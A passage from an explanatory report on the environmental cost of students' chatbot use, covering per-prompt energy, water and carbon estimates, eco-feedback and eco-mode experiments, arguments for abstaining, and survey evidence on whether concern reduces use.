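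The agent figure is one analyst's estimate, based on logs of their own use of coding agents, and no company discloses how much energy an agent uses to re-read stored text. Much of the 440-fold gap also exists because a programming task is longer than a short reply. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites a comparison by Panigrahy and Tyagi on identical tasks, in which agents used about four times as much energy per goal achieved as a single call to the model. The agents used less when they could call a tool instead of generating a long text.

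### Water and carbon

Google estimates that a median prompt uses 0.26 millilitres (mL) of water, or about five drops. This includes only the water its data centres evaporate for cooling, which averages 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour (kWh, or 1,000 Wh). Altman's figure was about 0.3 mL.

The GPTFootprint extension shows students a figure of 16.9 mL of water per prompt, which is 65 times Google's. It assumes 12 times as much energy per prompt and about five times as much water per unit of energy. Most of the difference in water per unit of energy arises because the extension uses a figure from Pengfei Li and colleagues, who included the water that power stations evaporate.

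Adding the water used to generate electricity gives a rough correction to Google's figure. Kaveh Madani, a co-author of the United Nations University report, told the Associated Press that generating electricity for the world's data centres in 2030 would take 9.3 trillion litres of water, not counting water for cooling (ABC News, *AI is an energy and water hog*, 2026). Spread over the projected 945 billion kWh, that is about 10 litres per kWh. At that rate, generating the electricity for a 0.24 Wh prompt takes about 2.4 mL of water, which brings the total to about 2.6 mL, or half a teaspoon.

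The French company Mistral reported 45 mL of water and 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token reply from its own chatbot. Elsworth and colleagues describe their 0.26 mL as orders of magnitude lower. Some of the gap is due to scope, because Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, which covers more than on-site cooling.

The carbon estimate also depends on the accounting method. Google's figure of 0.03 grams per prompt includes credit for the clean electricity the company buys. Using the average emissions of the local grids that supply its data centres, the figure would be about 0.09 grams. In both cases, about 0.01 grams comes mainly from making the hardware.

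### A student's year

*When LLMs Slow Down* (Kim, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an assumed 1,217 prompts a year, or 3.3 a day, in a tool that shows students their carbon savings. The number comes from web traffic statistics, not student logs, but it is plausible. Ines sent 60 prompts in October and 85 in November, and at that rate she would send somewhat fewer than 1,217 a year.

At 0.3 Wh each, 1,217 prompts use 0.37 kWh. At 2.9 Wh each, they use 3.5 kWh. For comparison, Lupetti, Cavallin and Murray-Rust (2025), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Prompting*, give 0.054 kWh for an hour on an efficient laptop and about 6 kWh for a day's electricity in a two-person flat.

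| | At 0.3 Wh per prompt | At 2.9 Wh per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in a year | 0.37 kWh | 3.5 kWh |
| Equivalent laptop use | 7 hours | 65 hours |
| Equivalent use by a two-person flat | 1.5 hours | 14 hours |

A year of prompts uses less electricity than the flat does in a day, even on the old figure. The prompts use about a third of a litre of water by Google's number, about 3 litres with the power stations included, and 21 litres by GPTFootprint's number.

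Students send a mixture of prompts. If a tenth of the 1,217 prompts were reasoning questions and another tenth were questions about long documents, the total would be about 1.3 kWh at Bahi's values, or five hours of the flat's electricity. Giving an agent one task a week would add 7.8 kWh, more than twice what all the typed prompts use on the old figure. The range for agents is wide, so the true addition could be anywhere from 3 to 15 kWh.

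Generating images also adds up quickly. In a two-day design workshop at the University of San Marino in 2023, 49 students generated 10,470 images with Midjourney and put 512 of them on the shared whiteboard. Lupetti and colleagues estimate that this took 0.6 kWh per student, assuming 2.9 Wh per image. That is more than a year of short text prompts at 0.3 Wh each. At the 1.2 Wh per image in the table above, the estimate would be about 0.26 kWh, still most of a year's short prompts.

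### The total, and where it falls

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency estimates reported in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The agency expects them to use about 950 TWh by 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. The United Nations University's estimates are similar, at 448 and 945 TWh. These totals cover all data-centre computing, not just AI. The consultancy Gartner forecasts that servers built for AI will use 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026.

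Data centres' total electricity use is rising even though each AI task needs less energy. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports growth of 17% that year, against 3% for all electricity demand. Growth was 50% for AI-focused data centres, while the energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the trade publication Enlit. More people are using AI, and for heavier tasks.

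Short text prompts account for very little of data centres' electricity use. ChatGPT answers about 2.5 billion a day, according to ABC News. At 0.34 Wh each, they use 0.31 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of the data centre total. At 2.9 Wh each, the share would be about half a percent. Agents could use much more. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked for 20 short answers and gave an agent ten tasks every day, the average power demand would be 63 gigawatts, about as much as that of all data centres in 2026.

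The effects also vary by country. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half the growth in electricity demand in the United States to 2030, more than half in Japan and as much as a fifth in Malaysia. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency warned in November 2026 that this growth could strain grids. Consumers' Association of Penang's *AI is Threatening Natural Resources for Billions, UN Scientists Warn* (2026) summarises Madani's remarks that the danger is badly planned data centres in places already short of water or electricity. He does not expect AI to exhaust the world's supply of either.

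Data centre operators can sometimes save water by using more electricity, or the reverse. Cooling a building by evaporating water takes less electricity than air cooling, so Google's policy of air cooling new data centres in dry areas saves local water but tends to use more power. A student cannot tell which data centre answered a prompt or how dry the area around it is.

### How well people estimate the cost

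For *From Perception to Action* (2026), Patkar, Rani and colleagues surveyed 77 people in March and April 2025. They report that 94.8% claimed at least some awareness of chatbots' energy use and that 88.3% misestimated it, but the 88.3% figure is unreliable.

One question asked how much energy a ChatGPT query uses compared with a Google search. Thirty-seven people answered five times as much, 25 said ten times and six said twice. Two said the same amount, two said less and five did not know. The 88.3% is 68 people, the total of the first three groups, so the authors appear to have counted everyone who thought a query used more energy than a search as wrong, but not the four who thought it used the same or less.

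But the paper itself gives 0.30–0.40 Wh for a prompt and about 0.04 Wh for a search, a ratio of 7.5 to 10. The 25 people who chose ten times were right, or as close as the options allowed. If they are counted as right and the four as wrong, 47 people (61%) were wrong. If the ratio is 7.5, five times is as close as ten, and only ten people (13%) were clearly wrong.

The energy a search uses is also uncertain. Google's last published figure, 0.3 Wh in 2009, would make a search about equal to a short chatbot answer. That figure is probably out of date, but the question has no settled answer, so nobody's response can be marked right or wrong.

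Another question asked how many prompts use as much energy as one full charge of an iPhone 14. The authors' answer is 30 to 40, but the options were 20, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so nobody could choose it. Of the 77 respondents, 36 chose 20 or 50, the nearest options, and 21 chose 1,000 or 10,000. These answers suggest that people's estimates differ widely, and that more than a quarter greatly underestimate the energy a prompt uses. They are weak evidence about students, because students and interns together made up only 13 of the respondents.

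### The argument for abstaining

The environmental case for not using a chatbot has three premises:

1. Sending a prompt has an environmental cost.
2. Not sending it lowers that cost.
3. The saving is worth more than the benefit the student gives up.

Prompts use energy and water, but whether a student reduces that use by avoiding AI depends on what they do instead. An hour on a laptop uses as much electricity as about 160 short answers, so a prompt that lets a student close the laptop 23 seconds earlier saves about as much electricity as it uses. There is no such saving if the student would keep the laptop open anyway. Avoiding AI can also be difficult because companies have built it into familiar products. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher on the sustainability of AI, described this to the Associated Press as a "bait-and-switch".

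Whether the environmental saving from skipping a prompt outweighs the lost benefit depends on the task. A student who can't understand a lecture without help gives up much more by avoiding a chatbot than someone who wants a recipe. Luccioni's examples of waste are multiplication and a recipe for chocolate chip cookies, for which a calculator or a book does just as well. Madani goes further: "The cleanest form of AI use is no use." In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), one respondent wrote that the environmental and social impact "isn't worth the small amount of time they would save me". In *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* (2026), a child argued that questions of opinion deserved fewer environmental resources than other questions.

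Critics reply that the saving is too small to outweigh almost any benefit. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, calls discouraging people from using chatbots a "pointless distraction" for the climate movement. In *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*, Masley starts from 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt, about nine times Google's figure, and then multiplies it by ten in case each user persuades ten friends to start. The result is still a 20,000th of an average American's daily emissions. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie checked Masley's assumptions and advises readers to stop worrying about their own use, in Sustainability by Numbers' *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*

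Philosophers debated this question about cars before chatbots existed. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) found no defensible moral principle that obliges individuals to cut their own emissions, even by giving up pleasure drives in a car that burns a lot of fuel. According to Hettinger's notes on the essay, *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong does accept that it is morally better not to waste fuel.

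One reply is that small acts count through their expected effect. Suppose a company builds another data centre for every million new users. Most new users change nothing, but each has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering construction, so on average each is responsible for a millionth of the data centre. Several philosophers defend this reasoning, including Kagan (2011) in *Do I Make a Difference?* Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that it fails. In the data-centre case, spare capacity could make the chance of triggering construction much smaller than one in a million. Even if the reasoning works, it assigns each user only an average share of the environmental impact, which is very small for a short prompt.

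Other replies are based on what people do together. *Don't Join the Joyride* (2019) defends a duty to give up pleasure drives even though one driver's effect is almost certainly insignificant. *Stop using ChatGPT*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Student Life, calls for a large-scale boycott of ChatGPT and Gemini, arguing that the harm comes from large-scale use. On the figures above, even a complete boycott of ChatGPT's text answers would save less than a thousandth of data-centre electricity. A boycott would have to affect video, agents or the companies' building plans to matter much for the climate.

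Universities buy for many students at once, so their decisions have a larger effect than one student's. Lupetti and colleagues considered the usual defences of AI use: that technology companies are responsible, that AI will become more efficient, and that gaming and streaming also use energy. They judged these arguments valid but insufficient, because universities ask students to unplug chargers and dim their screens while running AI classes that can double the electricity of laptop use. They described five positions a teacher could take, from accepting the environmental impact to refusing to use the tools.

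The electricity used by a university's chatbot subscription depends on what students do with it. If all 470,000 students whom California State University invited to its survey each sent 1,217 short prompts a year, they would use about as much electricity as 80 two-person flats. One agent task a week each would raise that to more than 1,700 flats. Masley, in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, reports that some large organisations have turned down chatbot access because of the impact of individual prompts, and thinks this is crazy. These figures support his view for text chat. A university that wanted to give every student an agent would need its own estimate, and only the supplier has the data to make a good one.

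## What students do when shown the environmental cost

Students cannot see how much energy or water a prompt uses while they work, so several research teams have built chatbot interfaces that display an estimate. They wanted to know whether people would send fewer prompts, accept slower or weaker answers, or carry on as before but feel worse about it.

Researchers call this kind of display eco-feedback. *Investigating the Effects of Eco-Friendly Service Options on Rebound Behavior in Ride-Hailing* (2026) includes Jon Froehlich and colleagues' definition of the term, which covers any technology that tells people about their own or their group's behaviour to reduce environmental harm. A home energy monitor is one example.

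Showing students the environmental cost of using a chatbot is meant to let them weigh a cost they may not know about. They also need a reason to act on it, and many psychologists think that reason is a personal norm, a person's own sense of moral obligation. If so, the display should affect students who care about the environment more than students who don't.

Kim and colleagues note that designers are often criticised for assuming that people will make sustainable choices once they have enough information. In other settings, the effect of such information can be small. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) reports that households typically cut their energy use by about 2% when they learn how it compares with their neighbours'. Chatbot use may be even harder to change. Graves and colleagues point out that eco-feedback usually targets habits that bring people little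 benefit or have a direct downside, such as burning extra petrol, whereas ChatGPT is useful and has little direct downside for the user.

### A running total beside ChatGPT

GPTFootprint, the browser extension that Graves and colleagues built at Princeton University, adds a panel to the ChatGPT page that converts the user's running total into hours of light from a bulb and cups of water. A pop-up appears after every seven prompts, and the user has to click "Continue Using Anyway" to close it.

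In early tests, people felt guilty and stressed but hardly changed their use, so the team added an Eco Score out of 100, modelled on American university grades. Each prompt lowers the score by 7 to 13 points, with the largest penalty for prompts less than a minute apart, and the score recovers by one point every 20 minutes. Students can therefore improve their score by spacing out their prompts, without saving any energy. Six prompts an hour apart leave a score of 76 and six in quick succession leave about 28, although the panel's energy estimate is the same for both.

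Nine college students used the extension for seven days. They also counted their prompts from the week before and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they cared about the environmental impact of their prompts.

| Student | Prompts, week before | Prompts, trial week | Change | Concern, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 51 | +9 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 34 | 29 | −5 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2, 4 |
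| 4 | 14 | 10 | −4 | 4, 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | +15 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | +5 | 2, 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | −1 | 5, 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | +3 | 3, 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | −1 | 3, 3 |
| Total | 113 | 134 | +21 | |

All nine students reported a new awareness of their environmental impact, but their total number of prompts rose by 18.6%. Four students cut their use, four increased it and one did not change. Student 5 accounts for 15 of the 21 extra prompts, and without that student the rise would be about 5%. Student 5 had some necessary writing to do, and Student 1 was applying for jobs. There was no comparison group, so the effect of the panel cannot be separated from the effect of a busy week.

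Four students became more concerned, but only one of them sent fewer prompts. The other three students who sent fewer prompts gave the same concern rating as before.

Five of the nine participants described feelings such as guilt, sadness or shock. One called the experience "mildly upsetting", but not upsetting enough to give up ChatGPT. Several felt that their own use made little difference to the total, and one wanted companies to take responsibility instead. They still rated their enjoyment of the extension at 4.2 out of 5.

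Some of the guilt came from the panel's outdated figures for energy and water. Student 2 found it "eye opening" that the total was more water than they regularly drank. But 29 prompts a week use about half a litre of water by the panel's figure, and about a teaspoon and a half by Google's. Most people drink more than half a litre in a day, so the student may also have misread the display.

The pop-up appeared ten times. In seven cases, the student sent another prompt within ten minutes. In the other three, the student waited between 24 minutes and more than a day, but may have been about to stop anyway.

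A larger experiment, *Visualizing AI Energy Use* (2025), also found no significant difference in behaviour between students shown different energy cues. At Texas Christian University, 168 undergraduates used versions of ChatGPT with cues ranging from a symbolic footnote to an interactive meter. Students wrote about reflecting more, particularly after seeing the subtler cues. Because the 168 students were split among several versions, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

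### Slower answers for less carbon

Kim and colleagues, in a paper from August 2026, gave students a way to cut the carbon emissions of a prompt without sending fewer prompts. Their chatbot had a default mode and five "eco modes" that were slower but, by the researchers' estimates, emitted less carbon. The modes combined three techniques:

- **Batching.** The chips work on several users' requests at once. Each request takes longer, but the requests share the electricity.
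- **Fewer processors.** Two chips run the model instead of four. They draw less power, which saves energy as long as the work takes less than twice as long.
- **Renewable routing.** The system sends the request to a data centre with cleaner electricity. The researchers assumed a move from the United States to Europe, which cuts emissions from 380 to 295 grams per kWh and adds 0.15 seconds.

Suppose Ines asks for a 300-token explanation, and the default mode takes half a second to start and 0.02 seconds per token. The table applies the researchers' ratios to that reply. The carbon column is a rough calculation from the same ratios and leaves out ordinary processors and hardware manufacturing.

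| Mode | Chips | Requests per batch | Time for Ines's reply | Carbon, relative to default | Students' satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 6.5 s | 100% | – |
| Eco 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 s | 73% | 3.64 |
| Eco 2 | 2 | 8 | 24 s | 18% | 3.03 |
| Eco 3 | 2 | 32 | 30 s | 6% | 2.76 |
| Eco 4 | 2 | 64 | 37 s | 4% | 2.35 |
| Eco 5 | 2 | 128 | 64 s | 3% | 2.06 |

Going from Eco 3 to Eco 5 doubles the wait and saves only another 3% of the default emissions. In Eco 1, nearly all of the saving comes from routing, because a batch of two takes 1.89 times as long as a single request, which cuts each request's share of the processing time by only about 5%. Routing alone would save 22% with a delay that few people would notice, but the students did not have that option.

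The participants were 89 computer science undergraduates on a compulsory ethics course at an American university. After trying the chatbot, they said whether they preferred each eco mode or the default. About 45% preferred Eco 1 to the default, and fewer than 5% preferred Eco 5. One student wrote that "Eco mode 1 was the only one usable." When asked about using such a chatbot every day, 65% said they were unlikely to and 22% said they were likely to.

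The students also answered ten questions about their personal norms. Those with the strongest norms had about 50 times the odds of preferring Eco 1 compared with those with the weakest, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 841, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even students with strong norms rarely chose the slowest modes, and so few students chose them overall that the statistical model could not estimate whether norms still made a difference there.

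Students who rated their recognition of the carbon savings higher were also more likely to choose an eco mode. However, the rating asked how much the savings had affected their preference, and anyone who had just chosen the eco mode would be likely to give carbon as the reason. The result is therefore weak evidence that the information caused the choice.

The menu called the options "Eco Mode", so students could tell which choice looked virtuous. They were also taking an ethics course, with teaching assistants on hand. Both probably raised the 45%, which makes the drop to below 5% more convincing. But the interface had no stop button, and some long replies took more than four minutes. Students might tolerate a slow mode better if they could cancel a reply or do something else while it ran.

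Students experienced actual delays, but the carbon savings they saw were simulated. Kim and colleagues estimate that Eco 1 saves 12 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt, about 400 times what Google reports as the total emissions of a median prompt. A main reason is that their default gives each prompt four chips to itself, whereas commercial services already process many requests together. Students shown realistic savings would have had even less reason to wait.

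### Choosing a smaller model

An interface can also offer a smaller model, which uses less energy and usually answers faster but less well. In the survey of 77 people by Patkar and colleagues, 69% liked the idea of an energy-efficient mode, but only 39% would choose one if it performed worse.

The team then built a chatbot with three modes and had 11 regular chatbot users try it for five days. The team recruited these users through its own contacts, so the results provide little evidence about students in particular. Each reply came with an energy estimate, and a dashboard showed the running total. The estimate was a fixed amount for overheads plus an amount for every token in the prompt and the reply. For a 100-token question with a 500-token answer, the estimate is about 0.46 Wh in Performance mode and 0.03 Wh in Energy-efficient mode.

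The 11 participants sent 278 prompts over five days, 56% of them in Energy-efficient mode. The prompts used an estimated 165 Wh, 47% less than the 309 Wh estimated for sending them all in Performance mode. This comparison probably overstates the interface's effect, because some participants might have used a small model for easy questions anyway. The total saving of 144 Wh would run a 10-watt bulb for about 14 hours.

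Participants did not shorten their prompts. Performance mode was used for fewer than a quarter of the prompts but accounted for 89% of the energy, and three heavy users were responsible for 77% of the total. An interface that moved only easy questions to a small model would therefore leave most of the energy use unchanged.

Patkar and colleagues warn of a rebound, in which people make up for weaker answers by asking again. By their estimates, a prompt in Energy-efficient mode uses about one-sixteenth as much energy as one in Performance mode, so trying Energy-efficient mode first and then resending the question in Performance mode uses only about 6% more energy than going straight to Performance mode. The rebound would be much larger if the weaker answers led to long exchanges with the more powerful model.

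Daily reminders and questions about energy may also have influenced the participants. Klesel and Messer avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning 365 British adults, only 22 of them under 25, to two groups. Both groups chose between a model with five stars for performance and one with three, but one group also saw an energy label like those on European appliances, with an F for the stronger model and a B for the weaker one. In the group without the label, 4.7% chose the weaker model, compared with 39.3% in the group that saw it.

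Both options ran the same model, but people in the label group who chose the "efficient" one were less satisfied than those who chose the other, with median scores of 5.33 and 6.00. Klesel and Messer interpret this as a placebo effect, in which low expectations made the same answers seem worse. That is plausible, but people chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Both groups sent about the same number of prompts, with a median of 4.5 for the efficient model and 4 for the other. The experiment had too little statistical power to rule out a small rebound, in which people use a model more because it is efficient.

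Two other studies, with more students, tested smaller sacrifices. *The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)* (Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) asked people, mostly students on an online course in Madrid, to vote for the better of two answers. Those who preferred the larger model's answer then learned that the other had used less energy, and 46% changed their vote. They had already read both answers, so they lost nothing by switching. Only these people got a second question, so votes could move only towards the smaller model.

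In *Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces*, Starke, Dauth and colleagues showed 93 people, just over half of them students, pictures of chatbot options that differed in speed, quality and environmental impact. Some participants also saw a green plant beside low-impact options and a dead one beside high-impact options. The plants raised the share of low-impact choices from 17.8% to 23.8%. With the plants, people accepted lower quality more often (15.1% of choices against 7.8%) but were no more willing to wait. The choices were hypothetical, and no one had to hand in the answers as coursework.

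### Children deciding which questions were worth it

Schoolchildren went further than most of the adults and turned down some uses of AI altogether. For *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?*, 16 children aged 6 to 12 took part in two sessions at a summer camp. In the first, they typed questions into a chatbot that estimated the water, carbon and energy each answer used. They could set limits, and a bar turned red when they exceeded them.

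One group set a limit of 100 mL for water but a much stricter one for carbon because "carbons were really bad". Another decided not to ask how many people were in the room, since they could count them, or how many Pringles cans are made in a year, since they could search for it. When the chatbot refused to reveal Bill Gates's credit card number, a boy complained that they were "wasting water for nothing".

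The children also tested ways to use less water. One told the chatbot to use zero drops, but it still used one. Another asked for a one-word answer to an algebra question, which cut the estimate from three drops to one. Students could likewise ask for shorter replies.

In the second session the children ran a virtual farm beside a lake they shared with other farms. AI could remove pests or draw a scarecrow, but each use damaged the lake. Several children chose to do the work by hand, even when it became difficult. The lake still declined because of AI use elsewhere, and one group began shouting, "Who's using AI?"

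The game encouraged restraint in using AI because players lost if the lake's health reached zero. Refusing AI could have been good strategy as well as a sign of environmental concern. Only seven of the 16 children listed chatbots among the AI they used, and the researchers did not check whether anyone behaved differently at home.

The children also had adults nearby asking them to think about each choice. A student working alone would need some other reason to pause. *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use for environmental protection, research shows* (Lundeberg, 2026) describes an experiment that added extra steps to image generation, such as searching for an existing picture first. The steps made people more inclined to use AI responsibly, while messages about environmental harm mostly did not. The researchers measured only intentions, but the result suggests that extra steps may change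 students' use more than warnings do.

### What a longer trial would need to measure

These experiments give no good evidence that students send fewer prompts when they see the environmental cost. They give better evidence that some people accept a small sacrifice. The share was 39% for the labelled model, about 45% for the mildest delay and 46% for the changed votes. The questions were too different for the similarity between these figures to mean much, and far fewer people accepted a long delay. Guilt was common in the GPTFootprint study, but its nine participants are too few to show how many students would feel it.

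A trial of whether eco-feedback reduces use would need to randomly assign students to see either the feedback or a similar display without the environmental message. A plain usage counter would work for the second group, such as the percentage of remaining tokens shown by the university chatbot described in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025).

It would also need far more than nine students. They averaged 12.6 prompts a week before the trial, and the week-to-week change had a standard deviation of about 6.5. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect requires 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² students in each group. Detecting a 10% cut, or 1.26 prompts a week, would take about 425 students per group, and detecting a 20% cut would take a little over 100. Nine students give only a rough estimate of the variation, and averaging over several weeks should reduce that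 variation.

*LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026) includes a proposal for a trial on energy use in scientific computing at several research centres. According to the proposal, much of the criticism of eco-feedback, which shows people the environmental impact of what they do, rests on short studies of small groups who probably already cared about the environment. A student trial could recruit whole courses in different subjects and run for a full term, to cover both quiet weeks and deadlines. It should then continue after students stop seeing the feedback, to check whether any change lasts.

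Counting prompts would not show whether students used less energy, because a student could send fewer prompts but attach longer documents, use a reasoning model, or move to a different chatbot on a phone. Researchers would need students' permission to record tokens, models and repeated questions across all their accounts, as well as energy figures from the companies that run the models. They should also ask students, before and after they see an energy display, to estimate how much energy a prompt uses, because a display with outdated figures can raise awareness while making students' beliefs less accurate.

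The trial should also track coursework and how students feel about using the chatbot. If a display discourages a student from asking about a lecture they did not understand, the lost learning could easily matter more than the third of a watt-hour saved.

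## Whether concern reduces use

The experiments with energy displays lasted minutes or days and tested only one of the three worries, environmental cost. Most of the evidence on whether worried students use chatbots less comes from questionnaires, in which the same people report both their opinions of chatbots and how much they use or intend to use them.

### Technology acceptance models

Researchers usually analyse these questionnaires with a technology acceptance model, a theory of why people take up a new tool. The first, which Fred Davis published in 1989, explains people's intention to use a tool by how useful and easy to use they expect it to be. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), from 2003, adds practical support, such as access and training, and social influence, meaning pressure or encouragement from people who matter to the user. Neither model includes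 the tool's risks, so researchers studying privacy concern have to add it themselves.

Students rate several statements for each factor, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the researchers fit an equation of this kind to the answers:

intention = β₁ × usefulness + β₂ × ease + β₃ × social influence + β₄ × perceived risk + error

Regression fits the model by finding the values of β that bring the predicted intentions as close as possible to those students reported. If worries about risk put students off using chatbots, β₄ will be negative.

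The published coefficients are usually standardised, so they are in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) instead of points on the scale. If the standardised coefficient for usefulness is 0.33, and two students answer alike on everything else in the equation but one rates usefulness a standard deviation higher, the model predicts that this student's intention will be 0.33 standard deviations higher. For example, if usefulness and intention ratings both have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and Ines, the history student, rates chatbots 0.8 points more useful than a classmate who otherwise gives the same answers, her predicted intention is about a quarter of a point higher on the five-point scale.

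### Pooled results

*Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education*, a meta-analysis from July 2026, combines the year's surveys of this type. Of the 151 records found, 119 met the inclusion criteria, but each pooled coefficient comes from only 11 to 20 studies, with up to 10,819 respondents.

| Relationship | All samples | Chinese samples | Other samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness → intention | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
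| Ease → intention | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Social influence → intention | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Attitude → intention | 0.58 | – | – |
| Intention → use | 0.52 | – | – |

A student who rates chatbots one standard deviation more useful is predicted to have an intention to use them that is 0.33 standard deviations higher. Since the coefficient from intention to use is 0.52, their reported use should be roughly 0.17 standard deviations higher (0.33 × 0.52).

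Results varied widely between the individual studies. For four of the six relationships in the meta-analysis, the range in which a new study's coefficient would probably fall included zero, so a new survey could easily find no effect. None of the six was about perceived risk or privacy. The meta-analysis pooled only relationships that enough studies had measured, so even in 2026 there is much more evidence in this literature on what attracts students to chatbots than on what puts them off.

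*The influence of privacy concern on AI adoption* (Thompson and Mullins, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on privacy. Across 644 people, it found a correlation of −0.32 between concern and adoption. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that people with more of one thing tend to have less of the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with differences in the other, so privacy concern accounts for about a tenth of the variation in AI adoption ((−0.32)² = 0.10).

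A tenth of the variance in adoption can still mean a noticeable difference between more and less worried people. If worry and adoption both follow a bell curve, about 40% of the more worried half would be above-average adopters, compared with about 60% of the less worried half.

The sample is small for a meta-analysis, smaller even than HEPI's latest poll. A meta-analysis needs at least two studies, so these averaged no more than 322 people each, and there can't have been many of them. By comparison, *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, a set of meta-analyses on privacy concern in all kinds of technology, draws on 305 papers from three decades. Allowing only for sampling error, the correlation Thompson and Mullins found could be between about −0.25 and −0.39. They report that the studies gave consistent results, but a test for consistency rarely detects disagreement among a handful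 of studies. They studied AI adoption in general, so −0.32 is not an estimate for students in particular.

An older meta-analysis by Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, did cover only students. It pooled 27 studies and found that intention correlated at 0.39 with expected usefulness, 0.58 with attitude and −0.17 with perceived cost. Perceived cost covers the drawbacks that students see in using the tools, so it is broader than privacy, yet it accounts for only about 3% of the variance in intention. The researchers converted regression coefficients into correlations with a formula that adds 0.05 to positive coefficients and nothing to negative ones. This slightly inflates the positive correlations, but not by enough to explain the gap between 0.39 and 0.17.

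It is tempting to set −0.32 for privacy beside 0.33 for usefulness and conclude that the two matter equally. But a correlation ignores every other factor, while a regression coefficient holds the others constant. Suppose that privacy concern and expected usefulness correlate at −0.3, because people who distrust a chatbot also tend to expect less from it. With Diao and colleagues' 0.39 for usefulness, the standardised coefficient for privacy concern would be

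(−0.32 − (−0.3 × 0.39)) / (1 − 0.3²) = −0.22.

About a third of the apparent effect of privacy concern would then belong to the lower expectations that go with it.

### Earlier studies of perceived risk

Surveys from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was new to many students, had mixed results on whether risk put them off. *Generative AI in Higher Education Assessments* (Oc, Gonsalves and Quamina, 2024) found that perceived risk was a significant deterrent among 353 students. It also cites a 2024 study by Gulati and colleagues in which perceived risk had no significant effect on marketing students' intention to use ChatGPT. Oc and colleagues suggest that risks such as a privacy breach become more real to students when they move from intending to use a tool to using it.

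A small effect can also exist when a result is not statistically significant. A survey of 350 students has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about −0.15, but it would usually miss one of −0.05.

In *How understanding the limitations and risks of using ChatGPT*, Al Murshidi, Shulgina and colleagues (2024) found that students who were more aware of ChatGPT's risks were more willing to use it, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The study covered 366 students in the United Arab Emirates in September 2023. The researchers conclude that informing people about risks may help them decide to use the tool.

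Another explanation is that students can know about a risk without worrying about it. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has more chances to find out that it invents references, but the questionnaire did not ask how much experience students had. The questionnaire's format may also have produced some of the link. Students rated their agreement with statements about benefits, limitations, risks and their own plans on the same five-point scale. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with every statement, could therefore link risk awareness to willingness even if neither affects the other. The study used a convenience sample that was 87% female, and it measured willingness with a single statement about whether students could envision integrating tools like ChatGPT into their "teaching and learning practices".

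### The overlap between deterrence and use

HEPI's 2026 survey asked the same students about both deterrents and use, but Stephenson and Armstrong publish the two sets of answers separately. In the survey, 94% of students had used generative AI in preparing assessed work, and 23% ticked environmental impact as a reason for being less likely to use AI. Even if all of the 6% who had not used it ticked environmental impact, the other 17% who ticked it must have used AI. The share of students who both used AI and ticked environmental impact is therefore between 17% and 23%.

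The 94% counts anyone who had *ever* used AI for assessed work, so it could include a student who tried it once and then gave up for environmental reasons. A question about how students typically work is a stricter test. In response, 13% said they mostly use traditional sources such as textbooks and rarely use generative AI, which leaves 87% who use it more often.

| Reason for being less likely to use AI | Ticked it | Ticked it and have used AI for assessed work | Ticked it and use AI more than rarely |
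|---|---|---|---|
| Biased results | 32% | 26–32% | at least 19% |
| Environmental impact | 23% | 17–23% | at least 10% |
| Not enough done to protect my data privacy | 18% | 12–18% | at least 5% |

At least four in five of the students who ticked bias had used AI for assessed work. The minimum was about three in four for those who ticked the environment and two in three for those who ticked privacy. Rounding in the published percentages could lower each minimum by about a percentage point.

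The overlap is limited evidence on whether concern reduces use, because almost any group of students will consist mostly of AI users. If environmental concern had no connection with use, the overlap would be 94% of 23%, or about 22%. If it accounted for every non-user, the overlap would still be 17%. The table shows that few deterred students avoid AI completely, but a student who sends half as many prompts because of the concern still counts as a user.

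Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, environmental impact became a more common deterrent, yet the share of students who had used AI for assessed work rose from 89% to 94%.

### Steady use and rising anger

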